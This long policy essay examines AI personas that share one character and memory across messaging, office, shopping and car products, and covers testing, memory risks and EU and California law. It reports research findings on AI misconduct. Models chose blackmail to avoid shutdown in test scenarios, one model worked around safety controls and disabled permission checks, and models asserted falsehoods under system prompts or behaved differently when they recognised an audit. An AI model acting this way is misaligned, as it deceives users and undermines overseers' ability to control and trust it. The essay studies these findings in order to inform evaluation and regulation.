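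The arithmetic of second opinions partly supports this reply, because three independent systems are more likely than one shared system to have a fault somewhere. A company with one system can also concentrate its testing on it. With shared memory, Ana can delete a planted note once instead of searching for it in five apps, and a company that recognizes a new attack can block it in all its products.

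But a company can't start repairing a fault until someone notices it. OpenAI released the update to everyone within two days, and its own tests had missed the problem. A company that changed one product first could compare it with the others, and users could switch to a product that wasn't affected. The company would also have to run two versions of the same persona for a while.

Restoring an earlier model doesn't undo what happened while the faulty version was in use. Someone may already have acted on its answers, for example by sending a resignation letter. The assistant may also have saved memories from those conversations, which the restored model could read later. OpenAI's account covers the return to the earlier model but doesn't mention checking the memories ChatGPT saved in the meantime.

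A central repair also reaches only the company's own products. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the models the company removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 remained available to outside developers, who could keep using them in their products.

Users may also disagree with the company about what needs fixing. Wu notes that OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o, while people in the campaign were asking to keep the warmth they relied on. A dangerous fault justifies an immediate change, but a company planning a change of character has time to give notice and keep the old version available temporarily. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and gave about two weeks' notice the second time it removed the model.

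## Does a persona tested in one product behave the same way in the others?

A persona tested in one product does not reliably behave the same way in others, because each product supplies its own instructions, tools and memories, and a test covers only one set. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, released as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The problems were "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt", and the company was still working on them in training.

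That fix reaches people who use Anthropic's own app. A business that builds Claude into a different app writes its own system prompt, so its customers benefit only if the business adds similar instructions. If Ana described a very bad night to the assistant in each app, the same model could answer her less carefully in one app than in the other.

### What differs between products

The system prompt can affect an assistant's honesty as well as its caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that in pre-release tests, Mythos 5.1 went along more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. If a shop's system prompt tells the assistant to call every supplement a bestseller, Ana could hear a false claim from a character that had always been candid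 with her in the messaging app.

A mistake can do more harm when the persona has tools. In the messaging app, a bad answer has no effect until Ana acts on it, but the office assistant may be able to send the email itself. Conversations also differ in length, from one sentence in the car to an hour late at night. A living-room speaker may answer children and guests, while a work account normally belongs to one adult.

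Even the model behind a persona can change while the name stays the same. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Models can differ in their priorities as well as their abilities. A study summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* used more than 300,000 queries to compare how models choose between competing values, and found that each model had a distinct pattern. A persona that runs on dozens of models, as Alexa+ does, could therefore weigh kindness against frankness differently from one question to the next.

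### What companies want to keep constant

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Claude may adapt its tone or take on another name and voice, but its underlying values and personality should stay the same, as an actor's do from role to role.

Business customers can give Claude a custom persona, restrict it to certain subjects and change many of its defaults. They can't turn it against the basic interests of its users, have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or stop it from pointing users to emergency help when a life is at risk. For example, a shop can tell Claude to discuss only its products, but if a customer says she wants to die, Claude should still tell her where to get help.

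OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sorts rules by who may change them. In the December 2025 version, business customers and users can't override the highest-level rules, but both can adjust the default tone. That version also added principles for users under 18, so OpenAI intends the same persona to treat a teenager differently from an adult.

An assistant can therefore be consistent without giving the same reply everywhere. Short answers in a car are compatible with both documents. But an assistant that admits uncertainty in the messaging app and hides it in the shop would not show the stable values that Anthropic describes.

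### Does trained character carry over?

The most detailed evidence comes from 2025 tests in which Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas. The models acted as a company's agent and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat, but the good behavior did not fully carry over once the models could act as agents.

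The researchers then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
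| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the encouraging one for a persona that appears in several products. In those chats, a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. The training still improved how Claude behaved as an agent, and it produced the best overall result on a separate audit of many other kinds of misbehavior. Most of the benefit depended on the quality of the replies. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

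Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not on the separate audit. Anthropic had used such copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Similarly, a company that trained its assistant against failures found in the messaging app could find no failures when it retested the app, even though the assistant's behavior in the shop had barely improved.

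The AI's name also affected its behavior. In one dilemma, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the rate under its own name was still high. Kutasov and colleagues think the model partly detached from the character that safety training had given it. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Opus 4.5 still did this. A business that renames Claude for its own app may therefore also change how it behaves, though the name experiment used an older model and an extreme scenario.

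A persona may also change when developers move it to a new model, even if they repeat the original character training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended character, then gave both the same training in how to behave, and the models ended up with different values.

A more recent assessment from inside Anthropic is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier results, in which some training transferred widely and similar-looking training did not. A company can't tell which kind it has from a test that resembles the training. None of this research measured how much the character of Claude,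 or any other assistant, varies between two consumer products, such as a chat app and a shop.

### Long and emotional conversations

A persona can also change within a single conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. It gave the example of a model that first directs a suicidal user to a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

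Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three open models drifted from their usual helpful assistant character during simulated conversations. They did this by finding a direction in the models' internal calculations that corresponded to acting as that character. The models stayed close to it in coding conversations, but drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to give harmful replies.

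If commercial assistants behave similarly, a test in Ana's office software would overstate how stable the persona is when she writes about panic attacks. The models tested were smaller than today's leading ones, and a company may have trained its assistant to resist drift. But the result is a reason to test a persona in the product where people confide in it, even if it has performed well in office software.

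The study did not examine the effect of memory. Starting a new chat normally clears the conversation that caused the drift, but if the assistant has saved a summary of that conversation, part of it may return the next day, possibly in another app.

### What companies test before release

Anthropic's September report is more than 200 pages long. It covers harmful requests in single messages and longer exchanges, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and honesty, and its behavioral audit includes a section on character traits. Anthropic also tested resistance to hidden instructions from outsiders during coding, computer use and web browsing.

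Some of this work compares products or configurations. Anthropic tested harmful requests with and without the claude.ai system prompt, and found that the prompt's safety instructions improved the replies. It also examined how switching to a fallback model affected the results. But the report's contents list has no section on memory, repeated sessions with the same user, or users moving between products. Individual tests may still involve memory, so the list shows only that Anthropic doesn't treat memory as a separate category of risk.

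In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the November successor to this report section by section. None of the 37 headings concerns memory, though the guide concentrates on what is new. It does quote a small example of why the product matters, in which teams using Mythos 5.2 for a biology exercise had operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use", and not necessarily to the model's ability.

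Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation that misbehavior which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. But the report concerns catastrophic harm, and a model could be safe by that standard and still tell Ana's manager about her health.

Tests of memory software, by contrast, examine the memory without the persona. *HEAMS* points out that two makers of such software, Mem0 and Hindsight, publish results for accuracy, speed and cost but not for privacy or security. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's new memory, described earlier, have a similar gap. The HEAMS tests are broader, covering privacy, deletion and planted memories, but only in chat. They leave out web browsing and other complex tool use, and don't check whether a system asks permission before recalling something when the user has required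 it to.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to aim for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports on a review of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an audit. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed, so these figures don't show whether the model behaves better or worse outside the audit.

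This is a particular problem for tests of memory. If an invented user mentions panic attacks once and then immediately asks for an email to a manager, the conversation may look like a test. A real user's stored memory contains years of recipes, travel plans and half-finished projects, so a convincing test would need similar unrelated material.

### Following one user through several products

Most memory experiments described earlier test one reply at a time, and Jain and colleagues found that tests without a user's history can mislead. A better test would follow the same simulated user through several products for weeks, with memory switched on and off. The percentages below are invented examples of how often the assistant might reveal or misuse something the user had said.

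| | Each product alone | Products in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory off** | 1% | 1% |
| **Memory on** | 3% | 8% |

In the runs with each product alone, the shopping assistant knows only what Ana told it in the shop. In the sequence, she uses the messaging app first, then the office software, the shop and the car, and with memory on they share one store. The extra failures that come from joining the products through memory are:

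(8% − 3%) − (1% − 1%) = 5 percentage points

Subtracting the top row removes any effect of the sequence that doesn't depend on memory. With simulated users, the top row's two figures should be nearly the same. If they differed, the products would probably be sharing information by some other route, such as a connected mailbox. With human participants, a difference could come from trust in a familiar character.

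The testers would plant several kinds of disclosure in the messaging app:

- Ana's panic attacks, which should stay out of an email that doesn't need them.
- Her medication, which should inform a question about supplements if she has allowed the shop to use it.
- Her mistaken belief about coffee, which no assistant should later present as a fact.
- A detail she afterward deletes, which should disappear from every product.

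The medication is on the list so that a memory system can't pass by storing nothing.

The testers would ask the same questions in the first, fourth and eighth weeks, since background software may rewrite Ana's profile in between. They would also run a version in which Ana talks just as much about something harmless, such as a new bicycle. If the office assistant became more flattering after both histories, the panic attacks would not be the cause. Changing the order of the products would show whether the shop affects later advice in the messaging app, and renaming the assistant in one product would test the effect that Kutasov and colleagues found.

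To check the character itself, the testers could put the assistant in the same situations in every product. They would compare how often it corrects false claims, how often it admits that it isn't sure, and how often it recommends buying nothing when that is the best advice. They would ignore differences in length or tone that the product's designers intended.

Testers may not see a memory's influence in the assistant's written reasoning, so they would still have to compare replies with and without the memory. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

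### How many conversations would be enough?

Suppose a company wants each user's chance of a serious failure to stay below 1% a year, and a typical user has 1,000 conversations in that time. If conversations are independent, the earlier formula for repeated replies applies, with *p* now the chance of failure in one conversation:

1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000 < 0.01

This gives a *p* of about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, the company needs enough tests that a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

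(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For small values of *p*, the number of tests *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, so the company needs about 300,000 conversations with no failures. If it decided in advance to allow one failure, it would need about 470,000. If the software that checks the replies caught only 80% of failures, the company would need about 375,000 conversations with none detected.

Smaller tests can miss failures that matter at this scale. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies. A problem that occurred in exactly 0.01% of replies would have about a 74% chance of not appearing in a test of 3,000 replies. The 1% target is also lenient for a large product. Across the 900 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in early 2026, it would allow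 a serious failure for 9 million people a year.

Conversations can't be assumed to be independent when the assistant has memory. A bad note saved in March can cause the same failure repeatedly across hundreds of later conversations. Suppose such a note enters the memory of 2% of users early in the year and causes a failure in one of every 50 of their conversations. A company could run 300,000 test conversations with newly created users, whose memories are empty, and never see the problem. Over the year, nearly 2% of all users would experience a failure, which is about twice the company's limit.

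The usual formula would also misdescribe this problem if the company did find it, because it relies on the average failure rate, which can be the same whether many users have an occasional failure or a few have them repeatedly. Here, failures would occur in 0.04% of conversations across all users. The formula treats conversations as independent, so it would estimate that about 33% of users had at least one failure in the year. In fact, only 2% would have any, but those users would have about 20 each.

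One solution is to count whole user histories instead of conversations. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of users experience a failure in a year, a company would need 299 simulated users to complete the year without one:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

At 1,000 conversations each, the 299 users would have 299,000 conversations, almost the same total as before. But each user's conversations must now happen in order, with the memory building up across the products. The calculation holds even if one conversation affects the next, as long as the users are independent of one another and resemble the people who will use the products. If a single model invented all 299 users, they might share the same habits and omissions, and so provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent users.

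A sample of 299 would also include only about three people from any group that makes up 1% of users. A company worried about teenagers or people with panic disorder would need to sample each group separately.

Software can simulate a year of conversations in much less time, but a study of real people can't be sped up, and the model may be replaced before the study ends. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November. Participants who joined in June and moved to each new version would have used three models in five months, all under the name Claude Fable.

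## What do existing laws require when an assistant joins up data across products?

In the EU, a company normally needs a user's explicit consent before its shopping assistant can use what they told its messaging app about their panic attacks. In California, it is mostly up to the user to ask the company to limit, correct or delete the data. Both also restrict what an assistant may do to its users, but none of the main laws deals specifically with a persona that appears in several products.

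As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have ruled on whether an assistant may carry a memory from one product into another. The closest cases concern advertising, model training and competition.

### Purpose and consent under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to personal data regardless of which AI persona presents it. Its principle of *purpose limitation* requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what a company must consider before reusing data for a new purpose without new consent: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards.

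Ana described her panic attacks to get help late at night. Using what she said to sell her a weighted blanket would fail on most of these points, while using her preference for short replies would probably pass.

A company can try to avoid the comparison by defining its purpose broadly from the start. Amazon advertises a single assistant with a shared memory, so it could argue that remembering a customer everywhere is the service itself. EU data protection authorities warned in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, Meta argued that it had to combine data from its services for people to use them seamlessly. The EU's Court of Justice doubted this because people could use each service separately under its own agreement, but it left the final decision to the German court. Amazon might have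 a better argument, since it offers the connection as a feature.

Even a good argument of that kind would not cover the panic attacks. Article 9 bans using health data unless an exception applies, and a contract with the customer is not an exception. A commercial assistant would realistically have to rely on explicit consent, and Ana does not give the shop that consent by confiding in the messaging app. She also can't consent on behalf of her sister, whose condition the assistant may have stored.

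The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The software might wrongly conclude that the user no longer has the allergy, and the user could then demand a correction. The paper notes that saved memories are usually kept in searchable storage, so a company can find and correct them much more easily than something a model learned in training.

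Finally, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which includes processing health data on a large scale. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, and joining the memories of two products could easily change it. But the company writes the assessment itself, and it must consult the regulator before it starts processing only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so Ana can't check whether anyone considered the messaging app and the shop together.

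### The Digital Markets Act

Article 5(2) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) deals most directly with joining up data across products. It applies to very large companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and to the services named in each designation. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a named service with data from its other services unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. The same condition applies to using personal data from a named service in a separately provided one, or the reverse. If a user refuses, the company may ask again for the same purpose no more than once a year.

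The Act lets the Commission designate virtual assistants. But Article 5(2) can apply to an assistant that hasn't been designated, because only one of the two services sharing data needs to be. Meta's designated services are Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and its advertising business, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads, a €200M fine*. Meta would therefore need consent to use WhatsApp data in a separate shopping service. Whether it needs consent to use that data in Meta AI depends on whether Meta AI is a separate service or a feature of WhatsApp.

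If neither service is named, Article 5(2) does not apply. The Commission named YouTube in its first designations in 2023 but decided not to name Gmail. Google would therefore need consent under the Act for Gemini to use someone's YouTube history, but not for Gemini to read their Gmail, unless the Commission has named Gemini itself. The GDPR would still apply. Article 5(2) does not apply to companies that aren't gatekeepers, whichever products they join.

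In April 2022, the campaign group ARTICLE 19 and others warned that a draft of the Digital Markets Act might let companies combine data after "a single opt-in" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Privacy experts call for amendment of EU Digital Markets Act article*, 2022). The final text requires a "specific choice" and adopts the GDPR's definition of consent. Draft guidelines from the Commission and the EU's data protection authorities explain what makes such a choice valid (*DMA and GDPR*, a notice from Croatia's regulator, AZOP). In May 2026, the Commission expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (Agence Europe, *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR*, 2026). Until then, it is unclear whether a single consent to a personalized assistant could cover data from messages, shopping and driving.

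In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2) for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between consenting to personalized ads and paying for a version without ads. Meta is appealing. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that from January 2026 users could instead share less data and see ads that are less personalized. TechRepublic's *Meta's Personal AI Agents Face EU Data and Profiling Rules* expects the same principle to matter for Meta's planned personal agents, which might draw on several of its apps. If so, Meta would have to offer Ana an equivalent agent that uses less of her data.

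### What regulators have done about assistants

When Meta AI launched in the EU in March 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies under the GDPR, said it still had questions about the assistant in WhatsApp. WhatsApp replied that Meta AI could read only the messages people shared with it, RTÉ reported. That reply doesn't cover where Ana's own conversation with Meta AI may go afterward.

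Meta has used AI chats to target ads since 16 December 2025, according to *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) by Proton, which sells a competing assistant. The ads appear on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to EMARKETER's *Meta faces EU pressure to open WhatsApp to Meta AI's rival chatbots*. Meta excluded the EU and the UK when it introduced the change, and said it would not use conversations about health to choose ads.

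In the EU, a platform like Facebook couldn't target ads at Ana based on her health even with her consent. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, confirm that the ban applies even when the platform has a valid legal basis for using the data. The ban covers only advertisements, so if an assistant suggests a blanket and nobody has paid for the suggestion, the ordinary consent rules apply.

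The most recent action came on 4 December 2026, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). According to the statement, several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages, but have now committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the other people in a conversation are unlikely to know that an agent is reading it. Several companies have also committed not to train on sensitive data, and the regulator is still discussing this and other issues with them.

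The statement names no company and covers only training. A company could keep all of these commitments and still give Ana's health details to its shopping assistant, because that involves no training. The regulator says it will continue to examine other data protection issues with agents.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often settles such matters without a formal ruling. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it wanted to train AI models on European members' data. After the DPC objected to parts of the plan, LinkedIn reduced the amount of data, added filters for sensitive content and improved its protections for minors. The *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the regulator "has not approved or found compliant" the training, but saw no need for further action at the time. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this kind of supervision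 as voluntary and aimed at changing products before launch. It can work quickly, but it leaves other companies without a precedent.

Italy fined Meta €805 million in November over access to Android users' photo galleries, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, 2026). Photo libraries are one of the sources assistants now draw on.

The best-known case about Meta AI in WhatsApp concerns competition. In October 2025, Meta banned other companies' general assistants from the business version of WhatsApp, and in March 2026 it let them back in for a fee. The European Commission (2026) provisionally concluded that the ban abused Meta's dominant position. On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore free access until its investigation ends or June 2029. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore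 WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order gives Ana a choice of assistants in WhatsApp, but it doesn't limit what those assistants may remember or where they may use that information.

*AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, by the UK law firm Macfarlanes, argues that the Digital Markets Act's fixed rules are poorly suited to AI markets, which may be why the Commission used ordinary competition law here. But the Act's rule on combining data doesn't depend on what technology a company uses, so it may suit assistants better than the rest of the Act does.

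### Manipulation, disclosure and the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, change what they decide, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that is likely to cause such harm.

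Both bans are narrow. If the shopping assistant deceived Ana into paying too much for a pillow, the harm would probably be too small for either to apply. If it told her that a supplement would replace her medication and she stopped taking it, the harm could be significant. Ordinary sycophancy is harder to bring under the bans, since an assistant that agrees with Ana because it has read her profile may not be using a purposefully manipulative technique.

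The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The transparency duties are now in effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), which covers developments up to early November. Ana already knows she is talking to an AI. She needs to know whether it is connected to the one in her messaging app, but the Act doesn't require anyone to tell her. The GDPR requires the company to explain how it uses her data, but the company can do this in a privacy notice.

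The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. A system is the finished software that people use, such as a model with an interface and instructions. The rules for systems depend heavily on their purpose, and are much stricter for software that screens job applicants than for a shopping assistant.

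A persona that appears in several products doesn't match either category. Its maker might treat the messaging, office and shopping assistants as three systems, or as one general-purpose system available in three places. The maker could meet the disclosure duty either way. Tests of the model alone, or of each system separately, could miss a leak between products. The GDPR covers this gap better because its duties still apply when Ana's data moves from one product to another.

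### Is a general assistant a companion chatbot?

US states have approached the problem through companion chatbot laws, which focus on the character and its emotional effect. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

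A general assistant with a warm manner and a memory could meet that definition, which depends on what a system can do. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* notes that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether it is a companion. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned businesses that the bill might cover virtual assistants and the chatbots on ordinary websites.

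The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The text is unclear about how this applies when one persona does several jobs. If "bot" means the software in each product, Ana's office and shopping assistants are probably exempt and only the messaging assistant is covered. If it means the assistant as a whole, the bot isn't used "only" for those purposes and could count as a companion in every product.

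A smart speaker is exempt only if it doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions or produce replies likely to cause an emotional response. This exemption seems narrower than Bass, Berry & Sims suggest when they treat home assistants as generally outside the law. A speaker that remembers Ana's panic attacks and asks how she slept might not qualify. A California Legislature analysis records that the bill lost some of its support after amendments exempted smart speakers and video games and replaced independent audits with self-reporting.

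New York's law, passed earlier in 2025, refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start conversations unprompted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader because it mentions neither. A company that removed memory from its assistant would therefore have a better argument in New York that the law doesn't apply. In California, it would have to argue that a familiar character without a memory can't sustain a relationship. The four-week trial described earlier would weaken that argument, because people grew attached to the chatbots whether or not the chatbots had memory.

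A company that runs a companion chatbot in California must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, it must by default remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. None of these duties limits what the chatbot may remember or pass to another product.

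### Ana in Dublin and in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, the California Consumer Privacy Act governs Ana's data. A company may use the data only as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected them, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context of collection. Ana can also tell the company to limit its use of her sensitive information to certain purposes, such as providing a service that an average customer would expect. These rules give her some of the protection of purpose limitation, but the company usually doesn't need her permission first. Loomba and Leong add that the law covers inferences used to profile a person, so a guess that Ana has panic attacks can count as her personal information.

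Since January 2026, California has also required businesses to complete a risk assessment for processing sensitive information. For processing that was already under way, they have until the end of 2027.

| What happens | Dublin | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| The shop uses her panic attacks to suggest a blanket | The company needs her explicit consent | The use must fit the context, and she can ask the company to limit it |
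| A social network uses them to target ads | Banned, even with her consent | Not banned outright, but she can object |
| The assistant deceives her into a harmful decision | The AI Act may ban it | General consumer law may apply |
| She tells the assistant she wants to die | The AI Act has no specific crisis duty | The company must refer her to a crisis service if the assistant is a companion |
| The shop uses the familiar voice without her memories | No specific rule | No specific rule |

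The last row shows the clearest gap. If a company erases the assistant's memory of Ana but keeps its name and voice, most of the data rules no longer matter, though her trust may still carry over. General consumer law bans misleading customers, so a company that falsely suggested the shopping assistant knew about her medication could be breaking the law. But no specific rule requires the company to tell her, without being asked, that the assistant doesn't know.

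Even when Ana has consented to shared memory, these laws don't generally require a company to tell her which memory shaped a particular answer, or that two assistants agree because both read the same note. They also don't require the company to test its products together.

Two EU proposals would fill small parts of these gaps. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November, would let people switch off chatbot "nudges" and give them control over purchases made by AI shopping agents, according to Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, covers both general and companion chatbots and would restrict how they use data from earlier conversations. But it is meant to protect minors, and Morrison Foerster doesn't expect it to be adopted before 2028.

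## Should making a persona persistent need its own approval and review?

The case for separate approval is strongest when a company lets a persona's memory pass between settings, such as friendship and work, and weakest when it only gives a new product a familiar name and voice. OpenAI and Anthropic have detailed rules for approving new models, but these rules deal with catastrophic harm, so linking Ana's messaging app to her office software would probably not trigger them.

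### What would count as a decision

A *deployment decision* is a company's formal choice to release a system or feature, with whatever tests and approvals it requires. Companies usually make one when they release a new model. Under the proposal, a company would also have to make one before any of these changes, even if the model stayed the same:

- It adds memory to an assistant, or lets the assistant read a new kind of record, such as email.
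- It links another product, so that the product presents the same persona, reads the same memory, or both.
- It offers the persona to a new group of users, such as teenagers or the staff of client businesses.

Before a company made a persona persistent, someone with the power to refuse would have to see how the products behave together and approve the change in writing. Small changes, such as rewording a greeting or saving one more memory, would not need this approval. The company could make urgent safety repairs immediately and review them afterward.

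Several changes described earlier would have needed approval. ChatGPT's use of past chats, from April 2025, falls under the first trigger. Amazon's decision to join the memories of Alexa and its shopping chatbot falls under the second, as does Google's plan to carry ideas between Gemini and AI Mode. A company could not avoid the rule by calling everything one assistant, because each place where people use the assistant counts separately under the rule.

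### The case for separate approval

The main argument for a separate review comes from *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, a guest essay by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in AI policy researcher Helen Toner's newsletter. Bogen argues that safety frameworks focused on a model's abilities were not designed for the risks of memory. Testers typically examine the model alone or with its tools. But once an assistant has memory, some of the risk comes from combining the model with what the assistant has stored about a person, so approving the model doesn't cover that risk.

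Bogen gives the example of someone who uses one assistant for work emails, blood test results and budgeting. She asks what would stop it from using all of that when it gives the person career advice or negotiates with a life insurer on their behalf. The CIMemories experiments support her general point, since the same model revealed more when its memory held more unsuitable facts.

Bogen also doubts that companies will restrain themselves. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are all exploring advertising in their chatbots, and quotes her as saying that the incentive to make money from what assistants know "will be hard to resist". Her essay warns against repeating social media strategies that relied on voluntary efforts. Her concern supports reviewing new links, but it also gives reason to doubt a review that the company runs by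 itself.

Toner wrote only the essay's introduction, where she says that the industry does not seem on track to mitigate, or even understand, the harms of personalization. In January 2026, Bogen and her CDT colleague Ruchika Joshi returned to the subject in the *MIT Technology Review* article *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier*. ITIF, the think tank that defends personalization, cites the article as an example of wider anxiety about how much digital systems should know.

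A workshop at Stanford in March 2026 started from a more favorable view of memory. Its organizers included the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The workshop's report, Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), proposes a memory that people control and can take from one service to another. Each service would receive only what it needs for a given task. In one example, a girl who changes math apps lets the new app see only her progress in math and how she likes to learn.

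Even so, the report calls for several safeguards that a reviewer could require: consent that users can limit and withdraw, a log of which service read which memory, and clear rules on who is liable. It also warns that a mistake could spread between connected systems, and that current benchmarks test isolated tasks even though memory can influence people for months or years.

Neither Bogen's essay nor the workshop report proposes this approval rule, and Stanford HAI states that the workshop was not designed to produce regulatory guidance. The essay and the report both focus on memory, so they provide little support for reviewing a product that shares only a character with other products.

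### What prompts a review today

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties for advanced models, comes closest to the second trigger. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example, when "integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A new link between products could therefore prompt a fresh assessment even if the model has not changed.

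However, OpenAI's framework is limited to severe risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An email that reveals Ana's panic attacks to her manager is far less severe. The framework does cover harmful manipulation, but its examples are election interference and other organized campaigns. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

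Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy, also focuses on catastrophic risks. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social impacts. But the sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use a model, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive assets. So Anthropic already accepts that a model's role can matter as well as its abilities.

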